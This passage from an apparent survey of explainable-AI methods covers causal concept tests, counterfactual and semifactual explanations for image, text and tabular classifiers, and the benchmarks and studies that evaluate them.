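The two columns are fairly close, but good service raises BERT's ratings by almost half a star more than it raises diners' ratings. A faithful explanation of BERT has to reproduce BERT's effect of 1.42, not the diners' 0.98.

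Abraham and colleagues used the edits to evaluate six existing explanation methods. Each method estimated the effect of an edit without access to the edited review, and its error was the distance between its estimate and the measured effect. They used three distance measures, one sensitive to the direction of the effect, one to its size, and one to both. They also added a simple baseline, which uses another real review with the desired combination of aspects in place of the edited one.

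This baseline did best overall, and only two of the six methods equalled it on any measure. TCAV was not one of the two. Much like FaithTrace, it computes the slope of a class score in the direction of a concept. The comparison was slightly uneven because the baseline used the direction of the edit, which TCAV did not have. Still, this is a poor result for methods already in use to explain classifiers.

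### Generated and matched counterfactuals

Paying people to rewrite reviews is expensive. In *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals*, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) compared two cheaper sources of *x*′ on CEBaB. For the first, they prompted a language model to change the concept and keep the confounding concepts fixed. For the second, matching, they trained a network to find the most suitable real review in a pool.

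Gat and colleagues averaged the error over 24 kinds of edit, five classifiers and the three distance measures. The error was 0.32 for ChatGPT, 0.30 when the prompt included a few examples, and 0.28 for T5, a small model they had trained on CEBaB's edited pairs. The best matching method had an error of 0.52, compared with 0.66 for a review picked at random. Averaging over ten counterfactuals instead of one improved every method. Matching was up to 1,000 times faster. Its error fell to 0.09 when they added the human-edited reviews to the pool, so it had done worse mostly because the pool seldom contained a good match.

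They also give a theoretical argument for using counterfactuals. They call an explanation method order-faithful if it ranks one concept above another exactly when the first has the larger causal effect. They prove that methods based on approximate counterfactuals are order-faithful, and that any method based only on observed data will fail for some classifier and some way of generating the data. To prove the failure, they add a hidden confounder that reverses the true order of two effects without changing the observed texts, so the method still gives the same ranking. The proof for counterfactual methods assumes that approximate counterfactuals produce, on average, the same prediction as a real intervention, so it doesn't apply if a language model's edits are systematically biased.

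*LIBERTy*, a benchmark published in January 2026 (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026), suggests that they may be. It shares two authors with the 2023 comparison and reverses its ranking. Its counterfactuals come from a causal model rather than from people editing texts. In the model, each concept depends on other concepts and on random noise, and GPT-4o turns the resulting values into a text, guided by a template and an invented persona. To make a counterfactual, Toker and colleagues changed one concept, updated the concepts that depend on it, and generated the text again with the same noise, template and persona. The texts are medical self-reports, job applications and interviews with nurses about violence at work. The best matching method had an error of 0.34, compared with 0.55 for language-model edits. The edits got the order of effects right 49% of the time, about as often as guessing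 would.

Toker and colleagues argue that the reversal occurred because CEBaB had been measuring how well a language model imitates human editing. People and language models both make small wording changes to a short review, so their edits are similar whether or not either captures the causal effect.

That is plausible, but the benchmarks also differ in what they hold fixed. Gat and colleagues discuss a patient whose message mentions a cough and a sore throat, where the cough may have caused the sore throat. Removing only the cough from the message measures its direct effect on the diagnosis, while removing the sore throat as well measures the total effect, which includes the cough's effect through the sore throat. A tester therefore has to specify which other features stay fixed. LIBERTy measures total effects, so changing an applicant's gender can also change the education and work experience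 in the application, whereas CEBaB's editors changed only one aspect. A rejected applicant who reads "because of your gender" would probably take it to mean the direct effect, but the total effect could be large even if the classifier responded only to work experience.

### From many image changes to one sentence

CEBaB starts with four concepts that its designers chose. For an image classifier, it may be far from obvious which concepts to test. Zablocki, Gerard and colleagues (2024), in *GIFT*, find candidates automatically and then test them by intervention. Their system has four stages:

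1. A counterfactual generator makes small changes to many images until the classifier's label flips.
2. A vision-language model describes the difference between each original image and its altered version.
3. A language model reads all the descriptions, along with the direction in which each label changed, and proposes general sentences such as "class 1 contains a red object".
4. An image editor adds each proposed concept to images that lack it and removes it from images that have it, and the classifier labels the results.

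The second and third stages can introduce errors, because either model may hallucinate, and the fourth stage is meant to catch them. Since editing images takes a lot of computation, a correlation score first filters out weak candidates. The score runs from 0%, when the concept and label are unrelated, to 100%, when the label perfectly predicts whether the concept is present.

Zablocki and colleagues first tested GIFT on 12 classifiers whose rules they knew. They trained each one on computer-generated pictures of coloured objects, with a hidden rule such as "contains a yellow rubber object". GIFT ranked the true rule first in 11 cases. In the other, the rule was "red metal object", but GIFT proposed only "red object", with an average effect of 42.9%, and "metal object", with 11.6%. Combining the two by hand raised the effect to 61.6%.

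For one classifier that did detect metal objects, the effect of "metal object" was only 24.2%, probably because many pictures contain several metal objects and removing one still leaves others. The size of an effect therefore depends on the pictures as well as the classifier, so a low figure doesn't prove that an explanation is false.

A classifier that labels faces "old" or "young" gave a real example of a correlate that is barely a cause:

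| Concept | Correlation with "old" (%) | Average effect (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Receding hairline | 29.9 | 2.0 |
| Neck wrinkles | 28.1 | 3.0 |
| Forehead wrinkles | 26.4 | 6.5 |
| Wrinkles around the eyes | 20.7 | 6.5 |
| Glasses | 16.5 | 11.5 |
| Drooping eyelids | 15.4 | 2.5 |

A receding hairline has the strongest correlation with the label "old", but glasses, which rank near the bottom by correlation, have the largest effect on the label when edited. Zablocki and colleagues suspect a bias in the training photographs, where glasses and "old" tend to go together. They also report that editing the hairline changed the label in the expected direction in 5.0% of cases. The average effect was 2.0%, so the label changed in the wrong direction in another 3%.

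The most practical trial used a driving classifier that predicts whether a car can turn right. A team that included two of the GIFT researchers had deliberately trained this classifier for an earlier study to output "cannot turn right" whenever there were vehicles in the left lane. Participants in that study who looked at images and outputs failed to identify the bias, but 65% of those given counterfactual images succeeded. When a language model was prompted to guess possible biases, its output never included the left lane. GIFT's output did, and GIFT measured an effect of 45%.

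GIFT also gave "dense traffic" an effect of 51%, higher than that of the planted bias. Zablocki and colleagues consider dense traffic a reasonable ground for not turning. But an image editor that fills a street with cars will usually put some of them in the left lane, so the planted bias may account for part of the 51%. GIFT's assumption that its edits leave other concepts largely unchanged therefore looks doubtful here.

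### Intervening inside the network

*CAuSE* (Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, December 2025) uses internal states to explain classifiers that take an image and a text together, for example to decide whether a meme is offensive. Such a classifier has an encoder, which turns the input into a list of numbers, and a classification head, which turns those numbers into a label. The researchers keep the classifier frozen and train a separate explainer, in which the small language model GPT-2 receives the encoder's numbers and writes a sentence. A second classification head then has to recover the classifier's label from GPT-2's output.

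GPT-2 is trained to write explanations like the reference ones, which were written by people or, for the memes, by GPT-4o with manual checks. The same training pushes the second head to give the same label as the original head, to have similar weights, and to react in the same way to an interchange intervention, in which a neuron keeps the value it had for one input while the network processes another.

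To illustrate the interchange, suppose one of the digit reader's neurons computes the closure term 4*c*, which is 3.6 for a closed-top digit. An upright digit with an open top normally scores 0.8 − 2.2 = −1.4 and gets the label "4". Fixing the neuron at 3.6 while the reader processes the open-top digit raises the score to 1.4 and changes the label to "9". A second network that works in the same way should switch too. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues penalise the second head whenever its output after an interchange differs from the original head's. They do this for a random 20% of the neurons at each training step.

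The researchers tested the explainer by adjusting the classifier's internal numbers until its label changed, passing the adjusted numbers to the explainer, and checking whether the explainer's label changed to match. Their composite score combines the level of agreement with the share of cases in which the explainer produced a usable label. In 10 of the 12 combinations of four classifiers and three datasets, the full method scored higher than all the explainers trained without the interchange. For the classifier VisualBERT on hateful memes, it scored 51.5, against 40.7 for the best alternative. For FLAVA on the same memes, it scored only 25.1, against 45.2.

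This score measures whether the labels agree, not whether the reason in the sentence caused the label. When one classifier answered "yes" to whether a photograph showed a storm, CAuSE's explanation was "yes because it is black and white". Bandyopadhyay and colleagues regard this as evidence of a shortcut, and they may be right, but they don't report testing it by putting the photograph into colour and running the classifier again. In another example, CAuSE correctly reported that the classifier had found "A juggler is performing outdoors" to follow from a picture, and gave as the reason that several people were standing in front of a building. That explanation gets full marks for its label, even though the reason doesn't show that anyone was juggling.

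According to the theorem behind CAuSE, the trained explainer has the same causal structure as the classifier. The theorem applies to the whole explainer, including the second head. That head receives GPT-2's scores for every word in its vocabulary, summed over the length of the sentence, rather than the printed sentence itself. These tens of thousands of numbers can contain a great deal of information about the classifier's state that the printed sentence leaves out. The "because" clause, which is the only part a user reads, could therefore still be a justification that GPT-2 learned from people.

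A separate comparison came closer to testing the reasons. A vision-language model ranked the explanations by how well they matched the classifier's label and the words and image regions that LIME, a feature-importance method, had marked as influential. CAuSE ranked first on all three datasets, though narrowly on two of them. This is some evidence for CAuSE's explanations, but it can be no more reliable than the LIME scores used in the ranking.

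### The surgical-intervention objection

Some philosophers doubt that tests of this kind can work on deep networks. Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020), in *Why Attention is Not Explanation*, start from James Woodward's account of causal explanation, in which an explanation must show what would have happened if things had been different. Researchers find this out by intervening. The intervention must be surgical, which means it changes one variable while the other relevant causes stay constant.

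One example is attention, a part of many language networks that gives each word a weight. Developers had been showing users the words with high weights as the reasons for a label. Two research groups then found that they could scramble the weights, or set most of them to zero, often without changing the output, and concluded that attention doesn't explain the output. Grimsley and colleagues accept this conclusion but think the experiments can't establish what attention does or doesn't cause. The attention weights depend on earlier layers, and the experimenters changed the weights without taking those layers into account, so the interventions weren't surgical.

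From this they draw the much wider conclusion that surgical intervention fails in a network with millions of interdependent parts, leaving only non-causal explanations. These include mathematical ones, like the proof that nobody can cross each of Königsberg's bridges exactly once in a single walk. They call a causal-sounding explanation from such a network "causal fake news", even if it satisfies its reader.

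The wider conclusion doesn't follow for changes to the input. After training, the weights are fixed, and an ordinary classifier always gives the same output for the same input. If a tester changes one concept in a review and nothing else, every difference inside the network results from that change. The tester doesn't need to hold the layers constant, because the concept affects the output through them.

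The edit itself does need to be precise, changing only the intended aspect. CEBaB's judges confirmed that the intended aspect had changed, but the workers often had to rewrite a good part of the review to change it. The new version may also be longer or angrier, and the measured effect would then include the classifier's response to those differences. GIFT's crowded streets have the same weakness. These are problems of degree that better editing and checking can reduce, and they don't make the explanation non-causal.

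CAuSE poses a different difficulty. Engineers can set any neuron in a frozen network to any value and hold the others still, which is about as surgical as an intervention can be. But it is an intervention on a neuron, and the explanation is about a photograph being black and white. Nothing in the training establishes which neurons, if any, stand for that. The interchange can support causal claims about the classification head without supporting the causal claim in the sentence. Here Grimsley and colleagues' warning about satisfying but untested stories is a fair one. (A related problem arises when language models explain their own answers, and researchers have devised separate tests for those.)

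### Causes that the test can miss

An intervention on one concept can miss causes that work together. Changing only the hairline had almost no effect on the face classifier, and changing only the glasses had an effect of 11.5%. Changing both had an effect of 24.6%, nearly twice the sum of the separate effects. When a face has several signs of age, removing any one of them may leave enough for the label "old", so a tester who removes them one at a time could conclude that none of them matters. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, 2026) looks for the smallest sets of concepts that are causally relevant together, and tests them by erasing concepts from the model. However, the number of possible sets grows very quickly with the number of concepts.

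No version of the test measures the effect of a concept that nobody has named. CEBaB would not reveal that a classifier gave higher ratings to longer reviews, because length isn't one of its four aspects. GIFT covers a wider range of concepts, but it can test a concept only if it appears in the altered images, in the descriptions of them and in the language model's summary. A high effect for "glasses" shows that glasses affect the classification, but not that they are the main influence or that the classifier responds to the glasses themselves rather than, say, dark lines around the eyes.

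The result can also depend on how far the tester changes the concept. For the closed-top 4 that the digit reader misread, lowering the closure from 0.9 to 0.6 would reduce the score from 1.6 to 0.4 but leave the label at "9". Someone who looked only at the label would wrongly conclude that closure did not cause the error.

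## Counterfactual explanations and how they are computed

Lowering the closure of the misread 4 all the way to 0.5 does change the label to "4". A counterfactual explanation reports a change that is large enough, and most methods look for the smallest one. Giorgi, Silvestri and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing XAI Narratives through Multi-Narrative Refinement and Knowledge Distillation*, state the task as an optimisation problem. Given an input *x*, a classifier *f* and a distance function *d*, find the input *x*′ that

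minimises *d*(*x*, *x*′), subject to *x*′ ≠ *x* and *f*(*x*′) ≠ *f*(*x*)

or report that no such input exists. The condition on the labels is validity, and the distance stands in for minimality. Anyone can solve this by hand for the digit reader. For a deep network, a program has to search.

### Searching for the nearest input

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed the search that later researchers commonly use as a baseline. They were writing about European data protection law and wanted an explanation that a company could give without disclosing how its system works.

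Where training adjusts the weights, Wachter and colleagues fix them and adjust the input, so as to minimise

λ(*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

Here *f*(*x*′) is the network's score for the altered input, *y*′ is the target score, and λ sets how heavily the gap between the two counts. With a small λ, the search stays close to *x* but may stop short of *y*′. The method therefore repeats the search with a larger λ until *f*(*x*′) is close enough to *y*′. At each step, the gradient of the score shows which way to move each feature, so the software used to train networks can also find counterfactuals.

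The answer depends on how *d* measures distance. For the misread 4, which has a closure of 0.9 and a slant of 0.4, straight-line (Euclidean) distance gives a closure of 0.506 and a slant of 0.351. Adding up the absolute changes instead gives a closure of 0.5 and leaves the slant unchanged. Each answer is correct for the distance it uses, but the second is much easier to put into words.

The choice matters more when features have different scales. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, their earlier grade-point average (GPA) and their score on the LSAT, the entrance exam. They chose data known to produce a bias against black students. The network predicted a score of −0.77 for one black student, on a scale where an average student scores 0. The table shows which changes would have raised that prediction to 0.

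| Distance | GPA | LSAT | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Original data) | 3.3 | 28.0 | black |
| Squared Euclidean | 5.3 | 28.9 | white |
| Squared Euclidean, scaled by each feature's spread | 3.4 | 33.4 | white |
| Absolute changes, scaled by each feature's spread | 3.3 | 33.5 | white |

With the unscaled distance, a point of GPA costs as much as a point on the LSAT, although GPAs vary far less, so the search asked for an absurd GPA. For another student it asked for 8.4. Wachter and colleagues recommend the distance in the last row,

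*d*(*x*, *x*′) = Σ<sub>k</sub> |*x*<sub>k</sub> − *x*′<sub>k</sub>| / MAD<sub>k</sub>

where MAD<sub>k</sub> is the median absolute deviation, or how far feature *k* typically lies from its median. It tends to leave most features unchanged. They also had to restrict race to the two values in the data, because the unscaled search had at first set this student's race to −0.3.

### Changes that could happen and changes a person could make

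The counterfactual about race would help a student who suspects discrimination, because it shows that the prediction depends on race. As advice it is useless, because it isn't actionable: the student cannot make the change. An altered input can also be implausible, meaning that no such input would occur, like a law student with a GPA of 8.4. (This is separate from the plausibility of an explanation, which is its power to convince. A reader who didn't know the GPA scale might well accept the 8.4.)

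Both requirements conflict with the aim of changing the input as little as possible. If the nearest counterfactual changes the student's race, keeping race fixed will normally require a larger rise in the LSAT score. Wachter and colleagues suggest calculating a change of income together with a change of career so that the result describes a realistic person, but this alters two features where one might have been enough.

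*Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues, 2022) cites a finding that in some domains 30% of counterfactuals from such searches were unlike the training data. Other researchers have tried to make the search produce plausible counterfactuals. One method uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds inputs but rebuilds unfamiliar ones badly. Adding the autoencoder's rebuilding error to the quantity the search minimises steers it towards realistic inputs. Another method, Revise, considers only images that a generative model can produce, but in one test on handwritten digits it found no counterfactual in 22% of cases.

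Wachter and colleagues treat the features as independent of one another. They defend this well for checking whether a clerical error caused a refusal, where a person wants to know what happens when only that entry changes. The assumption is less suitable for advice. One of their explanations, for a network that predicts diabetes, gives the insulin level at which a woman's risk score would have been 0.51, but she might not be able to change her insulin level without also changing her glucose level.

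### Changes too small to see

A strict search for the nearest input can fail badly on images. An invented classifier, for example, scores a 784-pixel greyscale photograph by multiplying each pixel's brightness, from 0 to 1, by either 0.1 or −0.1 and adding the results. If the score is 1.6 and the label changes at 0, changing 32 pixels by 0.5 each, in the right directions, is enough to reach 0. So is changing all 784 pixels by about 0.02, which a person would be unlikely to notice. The squared Euclidean distance is 8 for the first change and only 0.33 for the second, so a search that uses this distance will choose the change that is harder to see.

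Real image classifiers have the same weakness. Machine learning researchers call such changes adversarial perturbations and have developed efficient ways to find them. Wachter and colleagues point out that one of these methods, DeepFool, searches for the smallest change that alters the classification, which is "a counterfactual by a different name". The resulting counterfactual is valid, and the change is as small as the search could make it, but it could only be described as a list of hundreds of slightly lighter or darker pixels. Wachter and colleagues suggest that the altered images lie just outside the space of real images, and conclude that it is at least as important for *x*′ to be possible as to be close.

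In 2017 they thought that counterfactuals for images needed more research before anyone could rely on them. Image generators have since made visible changes easier to produce. In *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion*, Luu, Le and colleagues (2025) first identify the region that matters for changing the label, then combine an adversarial attack with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to alter the image realistically. The method works for ordinary classifiers and doesn't need a separate classifier trained to resist attacks. The result is still a picture, so a person or another model has to describe what changed.

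### What people change

Delaney and colleagues compared machine-made counterfactuals with ones that people drew. They showed 42 computer science students 50 handwritten digits that a neural network had misread, along with the network's label and the correct one. The students edited the pixels to help the network label each digit correctly. The researchers told half of them to make the smallest possible changes. They then ran four counterfactual methods on the same digits, including the one from Wachter and colleagues.

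Three of the four methods, including Wachter's, changed the digits significantly less than the students did, even the students who were trying to change as little as possible. But the network classified the students' digits with much more confidence. Over repeated runs with random neurons switched off, its average confidence was 0.94 for the students' versions and between 0.33 and 0.66 for the machine-made ones.

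A pilot with five people used 30 misclassified doodles. In one example, the network had misclassified a helicopter as a mushroom. People added rotor blades to the drawing, while the counterfactual methods changed a few pixels imperceptibly, except for Revise, which found no counterfactual.

Delaney and colleagues treat the human edits as the ground truth, which is reasonable for judging plausibility, but the edits are a poor standard of faithfulness. The students knew what a 5 looks like but not where this network's decision boundary was, so their drawings show what makes a good 5 rather than the smallest change that would have altered the network's classification. The researchers also averaged all the edits of each digit into one image before the comparison, which may have made the human versions look more typical than they were. Still, a person can understand the counterfactual "had it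 had rotor blades", and none of the four methods produced anything like it.

### Naming what the image lacks

Hendricks, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Counterfactual Explanations with Natural Language*, start from parts that have names. Ideally, they write, one would change the colour of a wing in a photograph and see how the label responds, but they considered this too hard to do with natural images. They look instead for evidence that is typical of a rival species and missing from the photograph. Their system builds on their 2016 generator of sentences about birds, and has four steps:

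1. It chooses the rival by finding the photograph of another species that is most similar in the classifier's internal representation.
2. The 2016 generator writes explanations for photographs of the rival, and a program extracts phrases from them, such as "yellow nape".
3. A checking network scores how well each phrase fits the original photograph, and the system keeps the phrase with the lowest score.
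4. A set of rules negates the phrase and adds it to a template, as in "This is not a Bobolink because it does not have a yellow nape."

The checking network needed examples of absent features, which people rarely mention when describing a bird. Hendricks and colleagues made these examples by swapping attributes. If someone had written that a bird had a red eye, "black eye" became an example of a feature absent from the photograph.

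The best version of the checker picked a feature that people had in fact attributed to the bird in 7.37% of cases, compared with 16.26% when one of the rival's features was picked at random. The contrast can also help distinguish similar species, such as the blue-winged warbler and the common yellowthroat. For a blue-winged warbler, the 2016 generator mentioned a yellow body, a black wing and a pointed black beak, which could describe either species. The new system added that the bird lacks a black face.

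However, Hendricks and colleagues never tested whether the classifier would label a warbler with a black face differently. They write that the text is "not meant to reflect the internal reasoning process of the neural network". The generated sentence justifies the label and mentions a rival class. A reader will probably take it to mean that a black face would have changed the label, but its validity as a counterfactual is unknown.

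Baia and Cavallaro (2025), in *Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations*, do run the classifier again, though on an altered numerical summary of the photograph rather than an altered photograph. Their classifier labels photographs "private" or "public". Their system, DeX, uses one model to describe the photograph and another to reduce the description to tags, such as "man", "woman" and "romantic moment". For each combination of up to three tags, DeX computes

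*x*′ = *x* − *e*<sub>c</sub>

where *x* is the list of numbers that represents the photograph and *e*<sub>c</sub> is the direction that represents the tags. If the classifier's label changes from "private" to "public", the tags become a candidate explanation. For a picture of a driving licence, one explanation was "license, woman, issuing agency".

DeX found a valid counterfactual for 99.43% of the correctly labelled private photographs in one dataset and 92% in another. CounTEX, an older method, reached 100% in both, but often altered more than 50 concepts at once. At most 35% of the things it named were in the picture, compared with 75% to 77% for DeX. Baia and Cavallaro use "feasibility" to mean that the named things are in the picture, whereas other researchers use it to mean actionability.

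In the dataset where DeX reached 92%, their test of 200 random noise changes per photograph flipped the label with a confidence of at least 0.5 for 46% of the photographs, and at least 0.7 for 26%. A flip on its own is therefore weak evidence that the subtracted tags mattered, which is why DeX prioritises flips with high confidence. DeX's explanations also can't include anything the tags omit. A photograph of three women at a wedding had only the tags "wedding dresses" and "green dress", although the presence of people alone may have been enough for the label "private".

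### Editing text until the label flips

A reader can see every altered word in a text, so text avoids the problem of invisible changes. *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MICE)* (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2021) describes a system that edits a text until the classifier gives it a chosen label.

They first train an editor, the language model T5, to fill gaps in text. They blank out the words that most affect the classifier's score, put the label in front of the text, and train T5 to restore the missing words. This teaches T5 which words go with which label.

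To make a counterfactual, the system blanks out part of the text and puts the other label in front. T5 fills the gaps with words that suit that label, and the classifier labels the result. A binary search tries blanking out different shares of the text, up to 55%, to find a small share that produces the desired label. T5 writes 15 versions for each share, and the system keeps the three most promising for the next round. It stops as soon as it finds a version with the desired label, or after three rounds.

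| Task | Labels flipped | Average share of words changed |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 100% | 17.3% |
| Newsgroup posts, by topic | 99.2% | 26.1% |
| Multiple-choice reading questions | 91.5% | 33.1% |

By a language model's measure, the edited texts were about as fluent as the originals.

When MiCE changed the rating at the end of a review full of praise from "7/10" to "4/10" and left the praise in place, the classifier switched from "positive" to "negative". To see whether this was a pattern, Ross and colleagues examined 902 reviews that needed only very small edits to change the label. When the target label was "negative", ratings such as 10/10, 8/10 and 7/10 were among the items that MiCE removed most disproportionately. They conclude that the classifier may ignore the content of a review that contains a rating. A person asked to justify the label "positive" would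 have quoted the praise, which would have hidden the effect of the rating that the counterfactual revealed.

MiCE's edits are not strictly minimal, because part of an edit might be enough to flip the label. Ruling that out would take too much computation, since a text can change in so many ways. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), which concerns counterfactuals that a language model writes for its own classifications, gives the same warning about generated text in general. In that paper, "more minimal" means only that more of the original text is kept.

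Newer systems use a general language model to make the edits. In *iFlip*, Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026) ask the language model for an edit, run the classifier on it, and send failed edits back with feedback. The feedback can be the classifier's confidence, a list of influential words or the language model's own criticism. The process stops at the first success, because further editing can undo it.

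When Llama 3.3 edited news articles to change the topic BERT assigned them, a single request flipped 41.6% of the labels, and iFlip with all three kinds of feedback flipped 97.5%. But the similarity between original and edited articles, where 1 means identical, fell from 0.71 to 0.46, so much of the increase in flipped labels evidently came from rewriting more of the article. On sentence pairs like those in e-SNLI, the same version of iFlip flipped only about 60% of the labels.

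### From a computed change to a sentence

After a search finds *x*′, the explanation still has to describe how it differs from *x*. A template is enough for tabular features, and Wachter and colleagues used one to generate sentences of the form "if your LSAT was 34.0, you would have an average predicted score".

Giorgi and colleagues use language models to explain counterfactuals more fully. One small model writes three drafts from the original and altered inputs. Another combines them and must also list the old and new values, which a program compares with the true ones. This check catches cases where the model has misread the change, but the prose could still differ from a correct list. They tested the method on decision trees rather than deep networks, though the writing task is the same.

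*From Counterfactual Edits to Human Narratives* (2026) applies counterfactual explanations to recommender systems. The quality of its summaries depended on both the counterfactual generator and the language model. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, made the summaries more correct and informative in nearly all settings.

*Explaining Low Perception Model Competency with High-Competency Counterfactuals* (2025) instead searches for an altered image that the classifier can handle competently. A language model then compares this image with the original to explain why the original was difficult. The explanation is about reliability rather than the label, so it is closer to a failure-mode explanation.

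### Necessary and sufficient conditions

A causal explanation and a counterfactual can involve the same feature but have different meanings. "Labelled A because of B" often means that B was sufficient for the label A, while "Had B been different, the label would have been C" suggests that B was necessary for it.

Wachter and colleagues give an example from MYCIN, an early rule-based program for identifying bacteria. Under one rule, a negative Gram stain and a round shape together are strong evidence for *Neisseria*. The combination is therefore sufficient for the conclusion, but MYCIN might still have identified *Neisseria* if the stain or the shape had been different, because another rule might have led to the same answer.

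*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) shows that counterfactuals can be about necessity or sufficiency. Its example is a classifier that decides where to take a friend. The classifier outputs "beach" whenever the weather is hot. It outputs "mountain" if the weather is mild and the friend likes climbing, or if it is freezing and she likes skiing. Otherwise it outputs "cinema".

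Suppose the weather is mild and the friend likes climbing, so the output is "mountain". Hot weather would have given "beach" and freezing weather "cinema". The mild weather is a necessary reason because any other temperature changes the label. It isn't sufficient, since a friend who likes reading would go to the cinema in the same weather.

Suppose it is freezing and the friend likes reading, so the output is "cinema". "Had it been hot, the label would have been beach" is a valid counterfactual. But the cold isn't a necessary reason for "cinema", because mild weather would have given the same output. Neither the friend's taste nor the two facts together are a necessary reason either. The counterfactual therefore doesn't justify concluding that the label was "cinema" because of the cold.

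Amgoud and Cooper prove that no method can avoid such cases entirely. A method that always gives an answer and builds it only from facts about the input can't guarantee that every change to those facts would change the label. Nearly all existing methods instead supply new values that are sufficient to change the label in the case at hand. The misread 4 fits this pattern. At that slant, "9" required a closure above 0.5 but not exactly 0.9, since 0.6 would have produced it too.

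### More than one valid answer

Most classifications have a great many valid counterfactuals. For example, the classifier would label the misread 4 as a "4" if its closure were 0.5 and its slant unchanged, or if its closure were 0.45 and its slant 0.8. Ross and colleagues compared MiCE's edits with human edits that flipped the same classifier on 76 film reviews. The edits were similar in size, but MiCE changed only about 30% of the words that people changed.

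Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different counterfactuals, because a single one may depend on something the person can't change. Their search produces different counterfactuals from different random starting points. DeX discards any explanation that another one beats on both confidence and closeness to the original, then shows the three remaining explanations that differ most from one another.

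The number of possible counterfactuals also limits what a reader can infer from any one of them. In the law school example, the counterfactuals for white students changed only the LSAT score, although the network was using race. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that doesn't change race is not evidence that race was irrelevant. Similarly, a lender could truthfully tell a refused applicant that a higher income would have led to approval, without mentioning that a different race would have too. A validity check wouldn't expose the omission, because the statement about income is true. To find it, someone would have to change the applicant's race in the data and run the classifier again.

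## Boundary-condition explanations of how far a classification holds

A counterfactual describes a change to the input that would have altered the label. People may also want to know how much the input could have changed without altering the label. For example, a borrower whose loan has been approved may wonder whether to ask for more. A boundary condition in this sense describes the label's stability, so it can't identify the kinds of input the classifier gets wrong.

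### Defining the semifactual

A semifactual explanation describes an input *x*′ that differs considerably from the original input *x* but gets the same label. Researchers have not agreed on a formal definition, according to Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026), in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*. One version, the Maximum Change Allowed, asks whether there is an *x*′ such that

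*f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) and *d*(*x*, *x*′) ≥ *k*

where *f* is the classifier, *d* measures distance and *k* is the size of the change. A counterfactual search looks for the smallest change that alters the label, and this search looks for the largest change that doesn't. Most researchers also want *x*′ to change very few features so that people can follow the explanation, which limits how far it can be from *x*.

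Another version, the minimum sufficient reason, asks for the smallest set of features that guarantees the label whatever values the other features take.

The two versions give different answers for the misread 4, which has a closure of 0.9 and a slant of 0.4. If only the closure may fall, the largest change that keeps the label leaves the closure just above 0.5, so the explanation could be "even if the closure had been 0.51, the label would still have been 9". The minimum sufficient reason is the closure of 0.9, because the score then stays above 0 at every slant, so the slant didn't matter.

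Someone who hears the sentence about 0.51 will probably assume that any closure between 0.51 and 0.9 would also have given "9". This is true of the digit reader because its score rises steadily with closure, but it may not be true of a deep network. A search that returns a single *x*′ has tested only that point.

Finding the largest possible change can also take too much computation. Artelt and colleagues show that many counterfactual and semifactual problems are NP-hard, so probably no method solves every case quickly. Some of these problems are hard even to solve approximately. *Even-if Explanations* (Alfano, Greco and colleagues, 2025) compared types of model by how hard such questions are to answer, and found linear and tree-based models strictly more interpretable than neural networks on that measure. Methods for deep networks therefore look for a large change without guaranteeing that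 it is the largest.

### "Even if" and "if only"

Psychologists studied semifactuals long before AI researchers did. Aryal and Keane (2023), in *"Even if" Explanations*, describe an experiment by McCloy and Byrne in which people read about a man who has an allergic reaction to an ice-cream sundae. Some read that if only he had not chosen the sundae, he would not have had the reaction. Others read that even if he had chosen the banana split, which also contains ice cream, he would still have had it. His choice of dessert seemed more of a cause to people who read the "if only" version and less of one to those who read the "even if" version.

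A boundary-condition explanation can correct a mistaken belief. A person who has been refused a $70,000 loan may think they asked for too much. If they learn that the bank would have refused even $10,000, they can look for another reason.

But people can also overgeneralize from this lesson. The misread 4 would have kept its label at a closure of 0.6, even though closure produced that label.

### Semifactuals from a deep image classifier

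For deep image classifiers, Kenny and Keane (2020), in *On Generating Plausible Counterfactual and Semi-Factual Explanations for Deep Learning*, developed a method called PIECE that changes features inside the network and then produces a picture of the result. For a correctly classified image, it works as follows:

1. PIECE adjusts the image until its label changes for the first time, and takes the new label as the rival class.
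2. It looks at the neurons in the layer just before the output and models how each one normally behaves on training images that the network assigns to the rival class. The model gives the probability that the neuron is active at all and the distribution of its values when it is.
3. It marks a neuron's value as exceptional if that value would have a probability below 5% in the rival class.
4. It replaces exceptional values with the values expected in the rival class, starting with the least probable and making only replacements that favour the rival.
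5. It stops just before a replacement would change the label. (Making all the replacements gives a counterfactual.)
6. An image generator produces a picture whose internal values are as close as possible to the altered ones.

One result was a "9" with a very open loop. It shows that the network would still have labelled the digit "9" even if the loop had been so open that the digit looked more like a 4.

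Kenny and Keane tested PIECE on 60 correctly classified handwritten digits. Its semifactuals had a larger total pixel change from the original images than those of two other methods. This result was fairly easy to achieve, because the other methods were designed to make minimal edits and stopped before the label changed. PIECE's images also became less plausible on some measures as the changes grew. Step 5 checks the label using the altered internal values, which the image only approximates, so a careful user would run the classifier on the image too.

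Another approach changes everything in an input that doesn't matter to its classification. *Relevant Irrelevance* (2024) calls the results alterfactual explanations. For a classifier that checks whether people are wearing face masks correctly, the paper shows images in which only the mask is unchanged, which indicates that the rest of the face was irrelevant.

### Do counterfactuals help to find semifactuals?

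PIECE uses a counterfactual as a guide, moving towards a rival class and stopping before it crosses into it, while other methods do without one. In *Even-Ifs From If-Onlys*, Aryal and Keane (2024) tested whether the guide helps by comparing four methods of each kind on seven tabular datasets.

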